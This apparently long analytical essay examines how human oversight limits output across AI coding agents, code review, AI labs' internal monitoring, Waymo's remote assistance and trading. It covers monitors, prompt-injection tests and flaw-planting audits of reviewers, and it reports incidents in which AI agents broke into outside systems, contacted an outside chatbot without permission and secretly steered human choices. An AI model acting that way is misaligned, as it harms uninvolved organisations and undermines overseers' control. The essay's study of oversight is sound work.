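Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts in Anthropic's earlier count and 97% in the figures it published in August 2026. A high rate proves little by itself, since most commands are safe. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one.

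The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused six of the 116 that the classifier allowed, so adding a human check to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would predict this drop, since it grows with the number of requests. But fatigue can't fully explain why people let through five of every six dangerous commands near the start. Automation bias could explain more, since people can trust the machine too readily from the first prompt. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related effect, anchoring bias, in which people agree with an AI's decision more often if they see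 it before forming their own, as they always do with a permission prompt.

The testers may also have been careless because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. Anthropic did look at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode and may keep manual approval for riskier work. An AI model graded the sessions, and Anthropic, which sells the product, published the results.

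If the testers' rates held in real work, someone asked to approve only eight actions would stop about one dangerous action in six, and someone asked to approve a thousand would stop about one in twenty. Approving everything would then be slower and less safe than approving a few things, although one in six is also a poor result. People may pay more attention to requests they rarely see. Claude Code users reject 39% of whole plans presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, but they may reject many of those plans because they prefer another approach, not because they see a danger.

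Having agents ask permission less often also has a drawback. Mitchell and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less its operator knows about the situation when the system needs help. A developer who sees only eight of an agent's 1,000 actions hasn't followed the other 992, and those may show why the eight are dangerous.

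*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft, each with 12 people. In the first, participants supervised an agent that browses the web. They could edit its plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions, and a running log showed them each step. Even so, ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from an aquarium's annual passes ended with a wrong answer, as did five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers. One participant believed a log entry saying the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, when the cart held only two. Several participants wanted to leave the agent running and come back later, but found the log too long and repetitive to catch up with.

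Experienced developers have similar difficulties and have adapted to them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 of them, 12 at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. But they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, for instance by treating code that passed its tests as correct. Interviews can't show how many errors these shortcuts let through. The developers were also heavy users at well-resourced companies, so people with less experience probably struggle more.

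### Remedies and their tests

Researchers have tested better displays more directly on people than any other remedy. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of summarising an agent's finished work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary of what the task required. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The third study tested a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy was not meaningfully better. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people who used the old log were. This kind of time saving would raise retained throughput but make oversight slightly worse.

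Replacing the person with a classifier did far better in Anthropic's experiment. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans in August 2026. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and asks for more independent evidence. His main worry is prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. An outside company hired by Anthropic made 720 such attempts on three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Willison still doubts that any classifier would catch a project whose ordinary-looking instructions tell the agent to install a malicious package. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm,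 as a sandbox does.

Caper takes a similar approach by making more actions reversible instead of asking about more of them. It can't reverse actions whose effects leave the sandbox, such as sending an email, making a payment or writing to a remote database. Wu and colleagues switched off network access in their tests for that reason, and they still recommend human review for high-stakes actions. Anthropic also recommends it for changes to live systems.

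Mitchell and colleagues want companies to help those remaining reviewers by building deliberate pauses into the software, rotating people before their attention fades and training them to recognise fatigue. They propose these measures in a position paper and don't test them. Pauses slow the work down, but much less when the agent rarely asks for permission. If the software made the reviewer spend two minutes on each of the eight irreversible actions, the pauses would take 16 minutes in total and retained throughput would be 84%. The same pause on all 1,000 actions would take 33 hours.

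## Software firms and AI companies where human review limits output

Permission prompts let people control what a coding agent does while it works. Most software firms also check the finished code. A colleague reads each pull request and approves it or asks for changes, and the company merges the approved code into its product. Each step leaves a dated record, so researchers can track how review changes when AI greatly increases the amount of code to check.

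### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The paper treats the results as an upper bound for the industry because the company put no limit on spending for AI coding tools and had many new projects, where AI helped far more than in old code.

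The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The pull requests also got longer, so the increase didn't come only from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces.

He and colleagues estimated the effect of AI by comparing each developer's output before and after first using an AI tool, then subtracting the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. Their preferred estimate is that AI had raised a developer's output by about 46% by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, which could be due to chance, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with practice.

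Across the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The company handled the increase mostly by giving reviews to AI.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
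| Eventually merged | 91% | 85% |

Human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved twice as many as before without comment.

These shares give a rough idea of how much the old review standard would have reduced output. If the company had required written comments on 39% of its pull requests, and reviewers had commented on no more than they actually did, it could have handled only 21/39, or 54%, of the pull requests it handled in April 2026. The same calculation for requiring some human review on 89% gives 76%. The reviewers could have spent more time on review, but that would have left them less time to write code. Both figures are relative to the company's actual output, and a rival that reviewed nothing might have produced more.

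Among pull requests that got a written comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first draft to merging before the surge, 114 hours at its peak and about 73 hours in 2026, still slower than before the surge. For all pull requests, the same measure peaked near 66 hours and then fell because a growing share skipped this kind of review.

Reviewing less did the company no obvious harm. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to submit bug fixes, relative to new features, in the two weeks after an AI-written pull request than after other pull requests. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that were never merged rose from 9% to 15%. They also warn that counting reverts and quick fixes misses many defects, outages and hard-to-maintain code. The human reviewers'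 comments may have caught few problems, the AI reviewers may have caught the same ones, or the damage may take longer than ten months to appear. A manager who sees only the company's own data has little reason to restore the old review standard.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run large AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use. This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific AI users account for it. Among heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In repositories that were active throughout,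 it fell only to about 40%.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. Those from developers with little stake in the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than those from core members.

### From more code to more software

Merged code still has to become a product that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier.

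Developers who had adopted every generation of AI tools, up to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes), and submitted 2.5 times as many pull requests. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases (finished versions).

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. The result depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort later on. If human effort stays fixed and both inputs matter equally, the standard formula for a model of this kind gives:

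stage output = (½ × *x*<sup>−3</sup> + ½)<sup>−1/3</sup>

Here *x* is the amount of material arriving from the previous stage, as a multiple of the earlier amount, and the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. Doubling the material raises the stage's output by 21%, and increasing it without limit raises output by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, and a stage that depended less on people would gain more.

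The gain from AI keeps shrinking after human review, because someone also has to decide what a new version should contain and publish it, and then users have to find it. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no rise in how much people used new apps in the first three months after release. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to discover them, but the data don't show which.

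This is good news for a firm that keeps human review, because removing the reviewer would speed up only one of several slow stages. Similarly, in the first example, a 30-minute client meeting made a five-minute sign-off matter much less. However, the figures come mostly from public projects, and a company that sells software may release it more efficiently than hobbyists do. The figures also count a trivial release the same as a major one.

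### Anthropic's agents and their idle time

AI companies use agents more heavily than ordinary software firms do. In October 2026, Anthropic published a study of its own staff, *How Employment Is Changing at Anthropic*. The economist Maxim Massenkoff and his colleague Peter McCrory wrote it with two outside researchers, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*.

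AI agents began working more hours than employees in March 2026, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. By August, agents worked six hours for every employee hour, and 19 in the research departments. Commits per engineer rose 5.1-fold between December 2025 and May 2026. Output grew less in other departments, where legal staff processed 3.1 times as many contracts each, salespeople closed 1.7 times as many deals, and recruiters made 1.4 times as many hires.

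Managing the agents has become a job of its own, which includes building systems to coordinate them and monitor their performance. This work, called meta-work in the study, rose from 10% of employees' interactive sessions with Claude in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

Reading time also limits how much agent output people can review. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, explains that the researchers converted each department's output into words and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. An employee in marketing would need 12 hours to read a week's output from their agents, one in the legal department 26, and one in finance 43. Non-technical staff overall would need about half a working week, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*. An engineer or researcher would need 424 hours, so reading for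 an entire 40-hour week would cover about 9% of the output.

Nobody needs to read everything an agent writes, since much of it doesn't matter once the result is right. In an extreme case described by Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to produce a machine-verified solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Reading what the agents wrote would take one person roughly 4,000 years, but a computer could check the proof. Liang allows this kind of check as an exception to the rule that checking grows with the work, but it isn't available for most of an engineer's 424 hours.

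The most quoted finding is that agents in interactive sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. By Amdahl's law, a company that took people out could run the same sessions five times as fast, so one that kept them would get 20% of that throughput. The 20% figure is probably much too low.

Elapsed time includes gaps when the user is at lunch or in a meeting, unless the researchers excluded them. An agent also waits for its next instruction, not just for approval of its last result. A rival that stopped checking results would still have to give its agents instructions, so it couldn't recover all of the idle time.

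A waiting session uses almost no computing power, so an engineer loses little by opening more sessions than she can attend to. Suppose an agent works for two minutes at a time, and she needs two minutes to read the result and reply. With one session, they complete a round every four minutes. If she rotates among five sessions, she completes a round every two minutes, while each agent works for two minutes out of ten. Output doubles even though the share of time each agent sits idle rises from 50% to 80%.

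Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The 80% is better evidence that people's attention limits the pace of work. In the example, making the agents ten times as fast would not increase the engineer's output, because she would still need two minutes for each round.

The use of agents also doesn't measure output. The researchers compared 192 engineers who had adopted coding agents with 74 who hadn't. Adopters produced much more code, with no significant difference in how often the company later deleted or reversed it. But the researchers caution that more code doesn't mean better code or more business, and that adopters may already have been more productive.

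The speed at which Anthropic's models improve is a measure closer to its purpose. Pistillo and colleagues cite a November 2026 estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, that AI was helping Anthropic improve its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. That is a large effect, but far smaller than one might expect from 19 agent hours per human hour.

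### What the monitors pass to people

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, use these figures to argue that AI companies are moving towards full delegation. They call this process *handoff* and divide it into three parts: doing the research, reviewing it, and deciding what to do next. The companies have delegated the research work the most. For example, Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merges. Review is moving quickly to automated monitors, while people still make most of the important decisions.

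They attribute the trend to Amdahl's law, under which each further handover brings a larger gain than the last. They cite the 80% of idle time as evidence, but for the reasons above it is weaker than it looks.

Amdahl's law is sound, but it applies to any slow step, including those that don't involve people. If AI had caused all of the doubling at Anthropic and had made its own share of the work almost instantaneous, about half of the original time would remain. Part of that time would go to people reading and deciding, and part to experiments that run on a limited supply of chips and wouldn't finish sooner if people gave up their decisions. Pistillo and colleagues quote an estimate that a company with all the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of its current computing power would probably make less progress than it does now. How much a rival would gain by handing the remaining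 decisions to AI depends on how that time splits between human decisions and experiments, which nobody has published.

Their best-known figure is that people review less than 0.01% of what the agents do. They derive it from the companies' statements. Anthropic says that its monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, about 100,000 a week, and that people examine about 50 of those. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people examine 0.00005% to 0.0001%, at least a hundred times less than 0.01%. OpenAI's figures from March 2026 imply that its monitors sent 0.001% to 0.01% of internal coding sessions to people.

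The arithmetic is right, but the figure covers only dedicated safety review, a limit given in the main text but missing from the summary. Employees also read agents' work when they answer questions, approve plans or comment on code, so it would be wrong to conclude that nobody looks at the other 99.99%. Anthropic's numbers come only from its most-used internal platform. Transcripts also differ in length, so a share of transcripts isn't a share of activity.

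A sample of 50 transcripts a week could be more useful than you would expect from the percentage, for the same reason that a sample of 480 benefit claims a year was. If Anthropic chose its 50 at random, it would examine 2,600 a year and have a 93% chance of seeing at least one example of a problem that affected one transcript in a thousand. But it chooses them from the monitors' flags after software has filtered and summarised them, so the reviewers won't see a problem that the monitors miss.

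The companies could afford to examine far more transcripts. If a person needed six minutes for each of the 100,000 flagged transcripts, reading them all would take 10,000 hours a week, or 250 full-time reviewers. That is about 7% of Anthropic's staff of more than 3,500. The six minutes is a guess, and a long transcript would need more. This review would cost wages but wouldn't lower throughput, because it happens after the agents have done their work, so competition over speed can't explain why the companies examine only 50.

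Reading more would help only if reviewers noticed what was wrong, and nobody outside the companies can judge whether they do. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting deliberate flaws in the agents' work and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security already tests screeners this way by adding fake images of weapons to their X-ray displays. AI companies have run similar tests on their monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts suggests that reviewers might do poorly, although its testers weren't the company's own safety reviewers.

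A small review team also has little spare capacity for emergencies. If an incident produced 5,000 flags at once, a team that examined 50 a week would need almost two years to review them. It could work faster in a crisis, though no one has shown how much faster.

### The decisions that people still take

According to Pistillo and colleagues, people at AI companies still set the broad direction of research and make the final decision on the largest steps, including starting an expensive training run, scaling up an experiment, and deploying a model inside the company or releasing it to the public. Senior staff, such as the chief executive, the chief scientist or a safety committee, make these decisions.

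Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request, while people supervised and approved the output. In one project, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful work left for a person was choosing the direction. Anthropic says that Claude doesn't work fully autonomously on any part of the research the company measured. Anthropic is considering a rule that people must approve certain decisions, but hasn't said which.

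People can set the direction without slowing the work, because they can choose next month's questions while agents work on this month's. This delays the work only if the agents run out of questions. A rival that let AI choose the questions would gain only if the AI chose at least as well as the people did, and a bad choice could waste a lot of computing power.

Go/no-go decisions add delay because the next step has to wait for them. The companies don't publish how long these decisions take, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose each new model needs four approvals that take three days each, or 12 days in all.

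| Time to develop a model without approvals | Time with 12 days of approvals | Retained throughput |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 192 days | 94% |
| 90 days | 102 days | 88% |
| 30 days | 42 days | 71% |
| 7 days | 19 days | 37% |

While models take months to develop, a company can have people make all four decisions and lose very little output. If AI shortened development to a week, the same committee meetings would reduce its output by almost two-thirds. The last rows of the table are far from present practice, and training runs would have to become much shorter first. The company could also recover some of the lost time by preparing a release while it waited for permission. But if development does speed up, a company that wants to keep these decisions will have to make them faster, with less time to think.

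The approval is worth its delay only if the person makes a real judgement. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which each participant worked with an AI agent secretly instructed to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. It's hard to say how much of this was the agent's influence without knowing how many would have chosen it anyway, but the result suggests that a person can have the formal power to decide while the AI that prepares the options largely determines the decision. Such an approval would add 12 days of delay without protecting anyone.

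### What incidents cost in lost time

A company that gives up oversight can also lose time if its agents do something that forces it to stop. This happened several times in 2026.

In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the pause covered training meant to prepare OpenAI's latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August.

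Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot without permission. According to the company's timeline, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, an automated monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).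 The Associated Press instead linked this pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

In the invented example, stopping completely for 14 days in a 180-day development cycle would reduce output by about 7%, slightly more than the four approvals did. One two-week pause per model would therefore cancel the advantage of deciding without people. The real two-week pause stopped only part of OpenAI's training, so the company lost less output, but the September pause covered much more of the training.

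It isn't clear that more human review would have prevented these incidents. In September the monitor and the person both reacted quickly, but the agent had already made contact. Requiring a person to approve the agent's access to outside systems in advance might have prevented this, but it would make every agent wait. Reviewing more transcripts afterwards would have changed little. Most of the delay in September came after a person had started looking, while they decided what to do.

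Companies also choose whether to accept the losses from a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work because they judged it unsafe to go on, but a less careful rival could have kept training unless customers, courts or regulators made it stop. Part of the damage fell on Hugging Face and the other organisations that the agents entered, which had no say in how closely anyone supervised the tests.

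## Robotaxis that call a person when unsure

Robotaxis are the largest test so far of automation that calls a person only for exceptions and needs an answer within seconds. A driverless taxi that has called for help may be stopped at a junction with traffic behind it, whereas an AI company's agents can keep working before anyone reads their transcripts.

### What the car asks

In *remote assistance*, the software drives the car at all times and sends a question to a person when it encounters something it can't interpret. Seven American companies described their versions in letters to Senator Edward Markey (2026). For example, when a Motional car encounters unusual traffic controls at a pickup point, it stops and sends an agent a description of the scene and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another route, and the car follows the advice only if its sensors show it is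 safe.

At Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, a pool of agents answers questions from the cars as they come in, and no agent is assigned to watch particular cars. The questions range from whether the cabin is clean to how to get around an obstacle. As in breast screening, software chooses which cases a person sees, so an agent can't stop a car that makes a mistake without asking for help.

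In *remote driving*, by contrast, a person steers and brakes over a video link, so delay matters far more. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond lag can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but told Markey it had never used it outside training.

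### Seventy people for three thousand cars

Waymo said in a letter of 17 February 2026 that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, half in the United States and half in the Philippines. Its fleet had more than 3,000 cars, or about 43 for each agent on duty. The cars made over 400,000 paid trips and drove over 4 million miles a week.

Seventy agents working around the clock put in 11,760 hours a week. Driving 4 million miles takes about 267,000 hours at an average of 15 miles an hour, which is a guess. The agents' hours are 4.4% of that, so the saving in driver labour is about 96%. Comparing 70 agents with 3,000 cars gives a saving of almost 98%, but that assumes all the cars need a driver at once, and many are parked or charging at any moment.

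The cars also drive nearly half their miles in California with nobody inside, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Even if human drivers could have avoided all those miles, remote assistance would still save about 91% of their labour.

A rival whose cars never asked a person for help would gain little more from automation than Waymo does. Waymo's agents work about 1.8 minutes per trip, while a driver would work about 40. At $25 an hour, the agents would cost 74 cents a trip and the driver nearly $17. The agents also hardly slow the service, because the journey takes most of the time and neither company can shorten it much. If questions delayed each 40-minute trip by half a minute, retained throughput would be about 99%.

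Agents are only a small part of the staff. Waymo also needs mechanics, electricians, cleaners, security guards, people who talk to riders and crews who fetch stranded cars, but it gave Markey no headcount for them. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) reports that the company also uses gig workers to close doors that passengers leave open. A taxi driver does some of this work unpaid. Suppose the fleet needs one more worker on duty for every ten cars, or 300 in total. On the same guess about speed, the fleet would otherwise need about 1,590 drivers on duty, so the labour saving falls from 96% to 77%. The rival without agents also needs those 300 workers, and saves 81%.

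None of the other six companies told Markey how many agents it had on duty. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three robotaxis, a rule they have since loosened. Remote driving needs even more people. In a simulation of freight trucks, *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found that 0.6 remote drivers per truck were enough to complete every tour with almost no delay, while 0.5 per truck completed just over 90% of the tours.

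| Arrangement | Vehicles per person on duty | Driver labour saved |
|---|---|---|
| A driver in every vehicle | 1 | 0% |
| Remote driving of trucks (simulation) | 1.7 | 40% |
| Former Chinese rule for robotaxis | 3 | 67% |
| Waymo's remote assistance, February 2026 | 43 | 98% by fleet size, 91–96% by hours |

Waymo's figure may be out of date. The company served six cities in February and 13 metropolitan areas by September (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). It doesn't publish exact fleet sizes. Waymo told Markey that its cars send fewer requests for help per mile as the software improves, and that it will adjust staffing accordingly.

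### How often the cars ask, and one wrong answer

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars ask for help. Waymo said that its agents answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before the agent replies. The car may ask for help even when it could confidently proceed.

If an answer takes 30 seconds and the 70 agents on duty spend half their time answering, they can give about 700,000 answers a week, nearly two per trip. That is far more often than an older estimate assumed. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports a calculation by Goodall that about 19,000 remote operators could support all driving in the United States. The calculation assumed one five-minute request for every 397 hours of driving, the rate at which Waymo's test cars disengaged their software in 2018. At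 that rate, Waymo's whole fleet would need less than one person on duty. Waymo has 70, which suggests that its cars request help much more often, or that agents spend much of their time on other tasks or in reserve.

The clearest known case of a wrong answer happened in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and prompted an agent in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. The agent replied "No", although the bus's stop arms were still extended, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

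Markey's office argues that this casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars reject bad advice. The doubt seems fair, because a car asks about the things its software is least sure of, so it is poorly placed to notice a wrong answer. But Waymo's software also makes this mistake more generally. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the company had recalled its vehicles in December after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes of school buses since the start of the school year. Waymo declined to give Markey details of incidents involving remote assistance, so the public can't tell how many of the 19 involved an agent.

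### How a queue behaves

A car's wait depends on how busy the agents are as well as on how fast they work. Suppose that one person answers every request, that requests arrive at random, and that most answers are short but a few are long. Let *S* be the average answer time and *ρ* the load, meaning the share of the person's time that answers take up. The average wait before an answer begins is:

wait = *S* × *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*)

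To derive this, let *L* be the average number of requests that a new one finds ahead of it, including the one the person is answering. Answering those takes *L* × *S* on average, and answering the new one takes another *S*, so each request spends an average of (*L* + 1) × *S* in the system. The average number of requests in the system is the arrival rate times the average time each one spends there. The arrival rate times *S* is *ρ*, so *L* = *ρ*(*L* + 1), which gives *L* = *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*).

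With a single agent at 50% load, the average wait equals the time it takes to answer, and at 90% load it is nine times as long. If answers take 30 seconds, the average wait rises from 30 seconds to four and a half minutes. A single agent therefore has to be idle much of the time to keep waits short.

Large teams avoid most of this problem. If 70 agents share one queue and are busy 90% of the time, the standard formula for several responders gives an average wait of about 4% of the answer time, or just over a second. A request waits only when all 70 are busy, and then one of them will usually finish within a second.

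Both results assume that the cars run into trouble independently. If 35 agents are busy on average, the number busy at any moment will usually be between about 23 and 47, so a team of 70 will almost never be fully occupied. A single event that affects hundreds of cars breaks this assumption, so sharing a queue no longer helps.

Suppose a power cut turns off the traffic lights in an area where 500 cars are driving. After every two minutes of driving, each car reaches a dark junction, asks whether it may cross, and waits for an answer. With 35 agents occupied elsewhere, the other 35 can give 70 answers a minute at 30 seconds each. Each car therefore gets an answer about once every seven minutes, so it drives for two minutes and waits for five. If each answer took a minute, which is plausible because exceptions tend to be the harder cases, the wait would be about 12 minutes. With 30-second answers,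 keeping each stop to 30 seconds would take 100 agents for that area alone.

*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) studies how many operators a fleet of driverless taxis needs. It finds that a fleet of 1,000 cars needs at most one operator per car, even when requests for help arrive in groups of 500. This is a weak guarantee, since a taxi company with no automation also needs one driver per car. The labour saved depends on how many cars can need help at once, which is hard to judge from an ordinary day.

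### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo later told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing (2026) that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to cross and wait for the answer.

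The first lights went out around noon, and the cars handled the outage for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for human help rose far above normal and answers slowed, leaving some cars standing at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so it overstates the number caused by slow answers.

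*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. The agency says it can't always separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, and that busy staff probably left many incidents unrecorded.

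Waymo's telephone hotline for emergency services also failed. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers could have reported the worst blockages, but they were waiting in a second queue, which had filled for the same reason as the first. The city had a similar but smaller problem in June 2025, when dispatchers had to call five times and the mayor had to send a text before Waymo acted.

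Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The order in which agents answered may have mattered as well as the number of agents. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents may have had to free particular cars first. A system that handles each car's question separately can't identify which car is blocking the others.

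### Fewer questions

Waymo's main response was to reduce how often its cars request confirmation. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company said it had introduced the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its larger scale. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which lets cars there cross dark junctions "more decisively" and with fewer requests. It also added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic lights, so staff can step in sooner. Blasting News reports that Waymo has increased its capacity to bring in extra staff during a crisis, but the company gave no numbers.

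During a power cut, one decision about a region therefore replaces hundreds of decisions about junctions. Waymo hasn't said who marks the region, so software may make even that decision. In the example with 500 cars, 12 agents could answer every car without a queue if each car asked at only one junction in ten. But a wrong mark would affect every car in the region, not just the one that asked.

Whether this made the roads less safe depends on how much safety the confirmations added. Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If agents almost always confirmed what the car already planned to do, the requests added delay and little safety. Waymo declined to tell Markey what share of requests changed a car's plan, so nobody outside the company can check.

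The company could also have kept the questions and reduced the number of cars. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, told Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are and will take cars out of service if necessary. In the example, 35 free agents could serve 175 cars without a long wait, so 325 of the 500 would have to park. If this happened for six hours once a year, the fleet would lose less than 0.1% of its annual driving, so giving up the questions would gain very little output.

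However, an operator can keep this loss low only by acting early, because cars that have stalled can't clear the road. In San Francisco, reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. The new alert could help, but members of the city's Board of Supervisors doubted that the company's changes were enough, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

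The blackout setting also helps only in blackouts. KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* (2026) reports that during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, several Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic until their batteries died, and tow trucks had to remove them. A company can write a rule for each kind of mass failure after seeing it, but for new kinds it needs either spare people or a quick way to take cars off the road.

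## Trading and missile defence, where people are too slow to approve each action

In electronic trading and missile defence, the chance to act may pass before a person has read a request for approval, whereas a stalled robotaxi can usually wait half a minute for an answer. People can still oversee these faster systems, but only by setting limits in advance or stopping a system that is going wrong. Software can also halt itself when it reaches a limit.

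### Races won by millionths of a second

Trading firms post prices at which they will buy or sell a share. When the share's value changes, for instance because American stock futures jump, those posted prices are briefly out of date. The firm that posted a price rushes to cancel it while other firms rush to trade at it. An exchange processes messages one at a time, so the firm whose message arrives first gets the whole profit, however small the lead.

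Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) measured these races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, using nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in autumn 2015. Unlike ordinary market data, the messages include failed attempts, so the researchers could see who lost each race and by how much.

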